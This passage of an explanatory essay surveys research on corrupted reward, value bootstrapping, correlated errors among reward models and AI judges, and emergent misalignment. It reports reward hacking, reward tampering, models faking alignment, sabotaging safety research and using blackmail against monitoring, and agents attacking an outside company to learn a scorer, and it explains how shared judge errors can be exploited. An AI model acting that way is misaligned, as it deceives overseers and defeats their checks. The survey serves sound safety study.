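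The environment has a starting state and ten levels of five states each. The agent moves to the next level at each step and returns to the start from the last one, so a full loop takes 11 actions. Every action earns a "somatic" reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which stands for bodily pleasure or pain. One of the five states on the last level is a trap, where the only available action is dangerous. The somatic reward doesn't reflect the danger, but a teacher adds a social reward of −100 for that action. The agent therefore has to learn to steer away from the trap on earlier levels.

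During the sensitive period, the agent receives both kinds of reward. It then stores its estimates as Q′, the teacher stops, and the researchers draw new somatic rewards, so that the agent has to go on learning. From then on, it uses the stored values as an extra, internal reward:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← Q(s_t, a_t) + α · [r_t + (1 − γ) · γ_m · Q′(s_t, a_t) + γ · Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The factor (1 − γ) scales Q′, which is a total over the whole future, to match r_t, which is the reward for a single step. A steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Multiplying by 0.1 turns this back into 1. Without the factor, the agent would add a whole future's worth of reward at every step and count the same rewards many times.

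The stored values also spread a penalty along the path that leads to it. With γ = 0.9, γ_m = 1 and no other rewards, the penalty of −100 becomes an internal reward of −10 for the dangerous action, −9 for the action before it, −8.1 for the one before that, and so on. Over a long enough path, these add up to −100. The remaining factor, γ_m, sets the strength of the stored values relative to the somatic rewards.

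Potapov and Rodionov compared this agent with one whose teacher never stopped and one that lost its teacher and stored nothing. They used three kinds of environment. In the first, each action has one fixed outcome. In the second, each action has two possible outcomes with random probabilities. In the third, the two outcomes are equally likely and are neighbouring states on the next level. The average reward in the table includes the −100 for dangerous actions even where the agent no longer received it.

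| Environment | Measure | Social reward continued | Social reward withdrawn | Social reward withdrawn, values stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcomes | Bad states | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| | Average reward | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.43 |
| Random outcomes | Bad states | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| | Average reward | 0.073 | −1.14 | 0.076 |
| Random outcomes, neighbouring states | Bad states | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |
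| | Average reward | 0.16 | −0.85 | 0.17 |

The agent with stored values did about as well as the one whose teacher stayed, but the agent that stored nothing went back to the trap. This supports the claim that an agent can keep a clear early lesson while its other rewards change.

The percentages are hard to interpret because Potapov and Rodionov don't say what they are percentages of. They can't be shares of all actions, since at most one action in 11 can be dangerous. They can't be shares of loops either, because if 30.2 percent of loops had ended in the trap, the average reward would have been below −1.7, and it was 0. The average rewards still rank the agents in nearly the same order, so the main comparison probably holds.

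The experiment leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. The early rewards were never corrupt. If the teacher had penalised a harmless state by mistake, the agent would have stored that lesson too. The states and the connections between them never changed, so the agent never had to apply a stored value to an unfamiliar situation. It also had no way to tamper with its rewards.

Another weakness is that Q′ contains the old somatic rewards as well as the teacher's lesson, because the agent learned it from the sum of the two. The old rewards did little harm here, since they were all below 1 and the penalty was 100. A smaller penalty would be harder to separate from those outdated rewards.

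### Inferring values from where another agent returns

Potapov and Rodionov suspect that people couldn't explicitly control an agent's values forever, so they suggest a second method, in which the infant agent works out the values of a mature agent, such as a person, and adopts them.

To do this, the infant first has to notice that the other agent exists. It can compare explanations of its experience with and without another agent, and prefer the shorter. The two-agent explanation starts out longer because it includes the other agent's rewards and the effect of every combination of actions. But the one-agent explanation treats the other agent's choices as random, which adds to its length at every step. In the simulations, the two-agent explanation eventually became much shorter. However, Potapov and Rodionov supplied both explanations, so the infant didn't have to find them.

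The infant then repeats one action in a given state for some time, counts how often it returns to that state, and does the same with other actions. For example, a house robot could play music whenever its owner led it into the kitchen, then stay silent there for a few weeks, and compare how often the owner led it back in each period. The infant uses the relative frequencies as Q′, its estimate of what the other agent values.

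In the simulations, the mature agent earned least when the infant pursued only its own somatic rewards. It earned almost as much when the infant relied on inferred values as when the infant received the mature agent's rewards directly. The infant didn't need to see the mature agent's actions.

This route needs no social reward, but it assumes that agents return to what they value. An owner who looks for keys in the hallway every morning returns there often without valuing it. An action can also raise the count just by making a place harder to leave, as locking the kitchen door would. The mature agent in the simulations was a simple reward learner, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people. Potapov and Rodionov also leave open how to combine the values of several agents.

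### Upbringing, scaffolding and accretion

An unmodified AIXI would need an upbringing too. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combines the state of its battery and body with a teacher's approval. It would start with almost no knowledge of the world, so without a teacher it would run out of battery. Hutter expects it to learn even from crude teachers if their rewards are biased in the right direction. He thinks the answers to many questions, including whether it would later threaten its teacher to get more reward, probably depend on how people raise it.

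This robot's goal is always to maximise its rewards, so its upbringing can change only what it believes about their source. If, as an adult, it finds a safe way to control its teacher, nothing from its childhood gives it a reason not to. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because doing so would kill it and end its rewards, but he refers readers to Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box. Potapov and Rodionov's change matters because it lets childhood shape the goal itself.

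The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two related ways to give an AI values in his book *Superintelligence*, which the discussion post *Superintelligence 20* summarises. In associative value accretion, an AI starts with some machinery for forming new values and acquires them through experience, as people seem to. In motivational scaffolding, programmers give the AI simple interim goals while it learns about the world, then replace them once its concepts are sophisticated enough for it to understand what people value.

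Bostrom, quoted in a chapter summary titled *Superintelligence* (2020), sees a difficulty with scaffolding. The AI may resist having its interim goals replaced because they are its final goals, not just means to something else. For example, an AI that wants to stack blocks can predict that fewer blocks will get stacked if its goal changes.

Potapov and Rodionov's agent partly avoids this difficulty. It adds new values to the old ones, and its early values form while it is too limited to defend them. But the most important human values depend on the most advanced concepts, and the agent may acquire those concepts only when it can already plan to protect its existing values. New values can also conflict with old ones, so a capable agent might resist adding them too.

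### Values that form before the agent understands reward

Potapov and Rodionov had to build a store for early values, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that ordinary training can produce an agent that cares about things in the world rather than reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent's network led to the rewarded action, rather than specifying what the agent should want.

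Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and put it away. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does, and it considers pressing the button itself. It predicts that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would then put away less rubbish. It already cares about putting rubbish away, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might have acquired, and suggests that this is why people usually don't wirehead.

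The argument depends on the order of events, because if the robot happens to press the button early in training, the reward will strengthen button-pressing instead. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can model the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. This resembles a sensitive period, but it also requires that the reward channel be out of reach until the agent understands it.

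Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for agents that get high reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing people whose main aim is to spread their genes. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Turner also argues that mathematical proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward don't settle the matter, because their conditions don't hold in the real world. These proofs assume that the agent tries every action, but a real agent that tried each one even once would soon destroy itself.

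Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is defined to maximise reward, but doubts that it resembles the systems people will train. The essay is about learners that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without using a model of the world to plan.

In Potapov and Rodionov's experiment, the agent without stored values soon lost its early lesson, which shows that ordinary learning can overwrite values. This doesn't settle whether Turner is right, because Turner's robot foresees such a change and avoids it. Potapov and Rodionov's agent used SARSA, which has no model of its own future learning, so it could not have done the same.

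### Replies to Turner

Turner's example of the red object assumes that reward and the intended goal always coincide during training, which is false if some rewards are corrupt. A robot that sometimes gets a high reward for standing in the shower will earn more reward in training by following the reward than by doing what its designers intended. Keeping the button out of the robot's reach stops the robot from pressing it, but doesn't prevent sensor faults or mistakes by the person who presses it.

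The writer Gwern makes a different objection in *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A learning algorithm that doesn't itself pursue reward can still produce an agent that does. Suppose we train a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one pays. If we stop training and make the right lever pay instead, the network will keep choosing the left. But suppose we train a network that remembers its recent rewards, and we sometimes change which lever pays during training. After a later change, it may choose the wrong lever about five times and then switch, without further training. Gwern argues that this network has learned an inner procedure that tracks which lever pays and maximises reward.

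This is a good reason not to assume that training always produces fixed habits. It also suggests that an agent's values may depend on how varied its training is, because a network has to track changing rewards to adapt to them. However, getting rewards is the whole task in the lever game, so the example doesn't show what an agent would do if it could choose between completing a task and receiving the reward for it. Turner uses that choice to define an agent that pursues reward.

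Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner acknowledges that language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, because they have read about it. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the start, and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still thinks training will not produce it by itself. The same point weakens Potapov and Rodionov's claim about infants, since a language model at this stage already has many of the concepts needed to plan tampering.

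The follow-up also distinguishes tampering with the reward signal from finding an unintended way to do a task, such as writing the expected answers into code to pass a test. People call both reward hacking, but Turner thinks nearly all the observed cases are the second kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate is evidence against a strong general urge to tamper in that model, but not direct evidence that values formed early in training were the reason, because, as Turner notes, different motives can produce identical behaviour.

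One reader of the follow-up thinks AI systems are very unlikely to care about reward itself, but doubts that the distinction matters much in practice, since both kinds of agent will exploit a faulty measure of success. Another reader finds it plausible that AI systems will care about reward, and argues that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. In this reader's view, people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime, rather than to protect other values. An AI that could raise its reward without harming its abilities would lack that reason to abstain.

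Another response, *Two notions of a goal*, points out that people learn most of the states they aim for from feedback, and keep doing so while they act. An agent whose training has ended only acts on what it has learned. If an agent keeps learning, as people do, later rewards can keep changing its aims, and the order in which it first acquired them may matter less.

An agent that wants to keep its values may also have a reason to interfere with the reward channel. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the original essay, writes in a note to it that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. It would not press the button for reward, but it might stop its owner from pressing it, even to correct a mistake.

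## Whether any feedback is independent and out of the agent's reach

All the remedies need some accurate feedback that the agent can't control, but they differ in how much. A bootstrapping agent needs accurate rewards during its sensitive period, while decoupled approval requires that corruption not depend on which action the agent asks about. Cross-checking tolerates many false reports, but to meet the condition in Theorem 19 it needs either a source known to be honest or enough sources whose errors don't coincide. The views first differ on whether designers can count on having either.

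### What coincidence costs

Suppose five people each tell the house robot whether a room is clean, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are. If they err independently, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Now suppose that half of each person's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading photograph that all five rely on. This cause strikes 5 percent of the time and makes all of them wrong at once. The rest of the time, each errs independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent, which keeps everyone's overall error rate at 10 percent. The majority is then wrong with a probability of

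0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

The majority is now wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, six times as often as before, although nobody has become less accurate. Adding people doesn't help much, because the shared cause means the error rate can never fall below 5 percent. If nine people were independent, their majority would be wrong about 0.09 percent of the time.

These figures are averages over all rooms, but an optimising agent doesn't visit rooms at random. Suppose there are 1,000 dirty rooms and anyone who misjudges a room does so every time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five people call a particular dirty room clean is 1 in 100,000, so the chance that this happens in any of the 1,000 rooms is about 1 percent. With the shared cause, it happens in about 50 rooms. A robot that looks for unanimous approval can stay in one of those rooms and never clean anything.

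### Reward models with the same blind spots

Something similar happens when developers train language models, often with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score a language model's answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether several reward models together are harder to exploit than one. At each of three sizes, they trained five networks from scratch on the same collection of text, varying only the random seed. From each network, they then trained five reward models for each of three tasks, for a total of 25 per task and size.

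The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. A panel is useful because they disagreed much more about the answers of a language model that had been optimising for one of them. In one summarising task, a language model wrote many summaries and a panel of five reward models picked the best. An evaluator preferred that summary to the language model's usual output 90 percent of the time when the five had different initial training, 87.3 percent when they shared it, and 85.3 percent when a single reward model made the choice.

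But the panel's members also had errors in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against a panel, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 percent in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, except when the panel scored factual accuracy, in which case they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers so far from the human data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The models then agree with each other, so the error can't be detected by looking for disagreement among them.

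Correcting the known errors may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on examples of the tricks that a language model had used against the original. When the researchers trained a language model against the new version, it used mostly different tricks, and its reward kept rising while its score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell.

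### Language models as judges

Developers also ask language models to judge answers directly, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

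A model judging another model's wrong answer tends to mark it as correct if it would have given the same answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for instance, marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes.

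A standard formula converts shared errors into a loss of evidence. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. In the example with the misleading photograph, ρ is about 0.47, so the five people are worth about 1.7 independent ones. However many judges we add, n can't exceed 1/ρ. (The formula describes how precisely a panel's average can be known, so it doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.)

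Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72 percent of items. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, adjusted for each item's difficulty, predicted about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent.

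Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability, and voting weighted by accuracy. These methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, more than any number of these models could provide. That comparison somewhat favours people, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 people would have become the reference answer and not been counted as a mistake.

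Newer models don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
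| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If GPT, Claude and Grok each erred independently 8 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. But frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models, so using models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Mixing the two adds independent evidence, but in this test the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges.

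Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because when three judges that are usually right all reject the reference answer, the reference may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels barely changed the correlation for the open-weight panel. But those judges disagree with the reference on over a third of pairs, so a few bad labels matter much less for them than for judges that disagree on 8 percent. The study also doesn't identify why frontier models err together.

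Other tests show a similar practical result. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which.

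Cross-checking can still help when the sources rely on different kinds of evidence. If five models all judge a kitchen's cleanliness from the same photograph, weighing the dust in the vacuum cleaner would probably reveal more than asking a sixth model. But the points above count against treating similar models' verdicts as independent when they agree.

### One honest check

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models use a source they know to be honest. In each round of a game, one of two options is worth a point and the other is worth nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the result. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

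If the reports flip after round 4, either the values have swapped or the scorekeeper is lying. Both explanations predict the same reports forever, like the house and its mirror image in the No Free Lunch theorem. Nik Khah then adds a verified record of the true reward in one later round. The scorekeeper is honest if the record matches the report for that round, and lying if it doesn't. One record is enough because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops.

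Nik Khah gave this problem to two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. The models saw 64 versions of the game, each in four wordings, and had to answer "honest" or "lying" with one letter and no written reasoning. The table shows how often they were right.

| Scorekeeper | Option values | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Unchanged | 84.4% | 61.7% | 74.2% |
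| Honest | Swapped | 75.8% | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Lying | Unchanged | 93.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying | Swapped | 93.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models almost always recognized when the scorekeeper was lying, but they also often said an honest scorekeeper was lying. In the first row, nothing had changed, the reports had never flipped and the record matched what the scorekeeper said, yet Qwen 72B answered "lying" 38 percent of the time. It evidently understood the question, because it always answered correctly in this situation when the prompt stated explicitly what had happened.

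Irrelevant details affected how accurately the models judged an honest scorekeeper. Both Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record was about round 6 instead of round 5. Llama was 21 to 32 points less accurate when the letter for "honest" was the later of the two answers. Neither detail made much difference when the scorekeeper was lying, and Nik Khah doesn't claim to know why. Telling the models that swaps were about as common as lying didn't help them recognize honest scorekeepers.

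Nik Khah had decided in advance to distrust results where a model did badly even with the answer printed in the prompt. Applied to each situation separately, this rule discounts the figures for Qwen 72B and Llama when the scorekeeper was honest and the values had swapped. A related rule discounts Llama's other result with an honest scorekeeper, because adding the record to a prompt that already gave the answer cut Llama's accuracy from 96.1 to 70.7 percent. Neither rule applies to Qwen 72B's 61.7 percent or to any of the Qwen 32B results.

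False accusations matter most when corruption is rare. If one scorekeeper in ten lied and Qwen 72B judged them with the same error rates as in the two rows where the values hadn't changed, only about 22 percent of its accusations would be correct. An agent that reversed every report from a scorekeeper it distrusted would then mostly reverse true reports.

However, the models usually did not act on their verdicts about the scorekeeper. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked which of two new options won, when only the scorekeeper had reported on them. If the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice is the option reported as losing. In cases where they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models chose that option only 12 to 20 percent of the time, and Llama 37 to 44 percent. When the prompt stated whether the scorekeeper was lying, the models chose correctly about 99 percent of the time, so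 they could work out what a lie implied.

All three models are older, and a model that could reason before answering might do much better. Still, the study exposes the theory's assumption that an agent will read a reliable record correctly and act on it. One such record would be enough for a CR agent, but a trained model may misread it, or understand it and still ignore it.

### Keeping the check out of reach

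An honest source is useful only while the agent can't alter it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

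Whether the agent can reach the feedback sources also affects their independence. If five people judge the house through one camera, a robot that can move the camera can mislead all five, so their shared error occurs whenever the robot chooses instead of 5 percent of the time. Likewise, a verified record is only another report if the agent can edit it. But keeping the sources out of the agent's reach doesn't make their errors independent, since the reward models that favoured lists did so without any tampering.

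To find out whether a set of sources is good enough, developers would have to measure how often the sources err together in the states the agent seeks out. They could train an agent on the majority verdict of five sources and, at several points in training, sample 1,000 of the states it has come to prefer. Auditors would inspect those states directly, without the agent learning the results. If each source were wrong 10 percent of the time, independent errors would produce about 9 wrong majorities, compared with about 51 under the shared cause described above. Auditors would also need to record each source's own error rate at every stage, because training could raise that too. If wrong majorities became much more common than expected from those rates, the agent would be finding the sources' shared mistakes.

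Auditors shouldn't rely on another model trained on the same data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as an evaluator, it detected less reward hacking than a language model that hadn't learned from the same human choices. Developers could then repeat the experiment with the feedback channel physically sealed off from the agent to see how many of the wrong majorities came from tampering.

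## Whether values learned from corrupted early reward can be corrected

After auditors find that an agent has learned its sources' shared mistakes, they still have to correct its values. If the agent keeps learning, accurate feedback can gradually outweigh the false feedback. A bootstrapping agent is harder to correct because later rewards have little or no effect on its values.

As an illustration, suppose the house robot has two options. Cleaning the kitchen is truly worth 0.8, and the robot knows this. Standing in the shower is worth 0, but a corrupted channel reports 1. The robot receives one report about the shower during its sensitive period and another as an adult, and it values the shower at

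w · (early report) + (1 − w) · (late report)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to early experience. If only the early report is corrupt, the shower's value comes to w, so the robot chooses the shower when w exceeds 0.8. If only the late report is corrupt, the value comes to 1 − w, and the robot chooses the shower when w is below 0.2. Storing values amounts to choosing a high w. It guards the robot against a sensor that fails in adulthood, but it also entrenches any failure in infancy.

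With a compromise weight w between 0.2 and 0.8, one false report isn't enough to mislead the robot, but only because the kitchen is such a good alternative. If the kitchen were worth 0.4, an early error would mislead the robot at any w above 0.4 and a late error at any w below 0.6. Every weight would then be vulnerable to at least one of the errors, and weights between 0.4 and 0.6 to both.

In the scheme that Potapov and Rodionov tested, the factor γ_m sets the strength of the stored values. If the robot stays in one place and its early estimates have settled, an early reward of x per step adds γ_m · x to each later reward. That corresponds to

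w = γ_m / (1 + γ_m)

When γ_m = 1, early and late rewards count equally. In the example, an early error misleads the robot if γ_m is above 4, and a late error misleads it if γ_m is below 1/4. Potapov and Rodionov also allow for an agent that ignores later rewards completely (w = 1).

Whether an error can be corrected also depends on its direction. A robot that overvalues the shower will go there and receive more reports about it. If an early fault instead made a good room look worthless, the robot would avoid that room and might never receive the report that could correct the error.

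### What each remedy needs during the sensitive period

Most remedies for corrupt reward assume that the agent keeps learning. The table shows what these remedies require of an agent that stops learning, and how much of their protection remains.

| Remedy | Needed during the sensitive period | What it protects | After feedback stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | A safe state or more than 2q sources for each state, and time to hear them | The forming of values | The agent keeps its conclusions but can't check them further |
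| Decoupled approval | An accurate supervisor, corruption that doesn't depend on the question, and many questions | The forming of values | Protection lapses, though trained behaviour may remain |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge plans in advance | The forming of values, against multi-step hacks | Protection lapses if the adult plans ahead |
| Assistance game | A sound model of the human, and a set of possible goals that includes the right one | Values and conduct, while the agent is still learning | It needs no reward, but its protection lapses when learning stops |
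| Consistency constraint from value reinforcement learning | States where designers know the sensor is honest | Later conduct, against planned tampering | Any error in the agent's beliefs remains |
| Quantilising | Many good states and few corrupt ones | Later conduct only | It still works on stored values |

Cross-checking can give a bootstrapping agent accurate values, but only if the agent explores enough before those values become fixed. Even for ten states, the proven upper bound on the exploration needed, though loose, was about 20 million steps. Suppose a robot can receive one report about the shower in each of five rooms, and two of the rooms give the same false report. The majority of all five reports is correct. If the sensitive period ends after the robot has received reports in three rooms chosen at random, there is a 30 percent chance that two of the three are false and form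 the majority. If it ends after only one room, the chance of a false verdict is 40 percent.

Decoupled approval also needs many updates because each one is noisy. In the example where showering adds 10 to every score, the average update is 0.25 in favour of vacuuming, but the standard deviation is about 3.7. If the robot kept choosing each action half the time, roughly one robot in four would have moved towards the shower overall after 100 updates. The expected total would exceed two standard deviations of the total only after about 900 updates. A robot that keeps learning can recover from an unlucky start, but a bootstrapping agent might store the early error.

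MONA trains an agent that doesn't plan ahead, but Potapov and Rodionov's adult agent may have to plan many steps ahead to reach the states it values. MONA's training doesn't guarantee that such an agent will avoid tampering with its feedback.

In an assistance game, the owner can correct a robot that has misread them, provided that it is still learning. If the robot's beliefs become fixed after a sensitive period, its initial model of human behaviour has to be right, because the owner can't correct it later. Even without such a period, the robot may stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing left to learn, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

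The consistency constraint does little for an infant, whose tampering is mostly accidental. Quantilising doesn't improve the infant's values either, but it limits the harm from an error already stored in them, because the adult chooses at random among the states it values highly. If 31 of those states are good and one is the shower, the robot will pick the shower about 3 percent of the time. It needs no further reward to choose this way.

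### Early experience in deep reinforcement learning

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) is relevant to claims about early training, although it did not involve corrupted rewards. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, they collected 100 data points and updated the agent on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps of experience.

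They then tested whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a new agent that started with the first one's data learned quickly and performed nearly as well as possible. The data was therefore adequate, but the first network had lost the ability to learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset the last layers of the network periodically and keep the stored experience. For one algorithm, this raised the average score over the middle half of results on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48. Deleting the stored experience as well made performance much worse.

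This suggests that a bootstrapping agent should store the evidence for its values, not just the values. Its designers could then discard a bad conclusion and let the agent learn again. But if every stored report gives the shower a value of 1, the agent will relearn the same mistake. The record has to contain some accurate reports, or the designers have to find and remove the false ones.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that more recent work has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and toward measurable changes such as neurons that stop responding and network weights that grow too large. A network may therefore be hard to correct because it has become bad at learning, whatever values it holds.

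Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that remain competent but pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another game, agents got rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

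All these rewards were accurate, but they were the same whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This suggests that varying an agent's early experience can help, but it doesn't show how hard the goal would be to change later, because the main tests involved no further training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving a planning agent's model of the world can make matters worse if its model of reward is biased, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

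### When rewarded cheating spreads

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming tasks with faulty rewards, which the models could earn by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

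Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report how well MacDiarmid and colleagues' mitigations worked:

- Safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment on chat-like tests. But when the models had to carry out tasks as agents, up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some tests.
- Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. This means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as misbehaving.
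- Adding such a prompt to finished episodes and then training a model on them did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tests.

The first result is the most relevant to correction. Accurate feedback given after the corrupt rewards fixed the behaviour in some situations but not in others. In terms of the opening example, it was as though w were near 0 in conversation and as high as 0.7 in some agentic tasks.

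Dubiński and colleagues found a weaker version of this in experiments that used example answers instead of rewards. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a prompt asked it to format its answers like code, 0.41 percent were misaligned, mainly on two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these prompts.

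Mixing the good and bad examples was less effective. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o also looked safe on the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned under the code-like prompt. The two experiments used different amounts of data, so they don't isolate the effect of order. Still, they don't support the idea that bad examples are hardest to correct when they come first.

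Jose and Stastny tested whether an early lesson could protect a model against later corrupt rewards. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at two ways to cheat. The model could end the program before the tests ran, or write the expected answers into its code. They then measured misalignment with ten scores, including one for whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system.

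The averages for models that had learned to cheat ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five training runs. With inoculation prompting, models still cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to. (Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.)

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this, defending the idea in debates and judging its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning with the faulty tests, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, higher than in any run without the documents.

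Part of this increase came from the documents themselves, which made the model do worse on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that the model had learned from its original training text.

The documents did have an effect in another experiment, where about 19,000 of them described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after learning to cheat. The early lesson seems able to create a new association but not to override an old one. The evidence comes from one model and one set of programming tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might still override one.

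Jose and Stastny's model passed a wide range of tests of its beliefs, but those tests did not predict how it would respond to later rewards. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a bootstrapping agent's values before releasing it.

### How far language-model training resembles infancy

Unlike Potapov and Rodionov's infant, a language model acquires most of its knowledge before it receives any reward. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards. Pretraining resembles infancy because it comes first and shapes what follows, but the model receives no reward until that stage is over.

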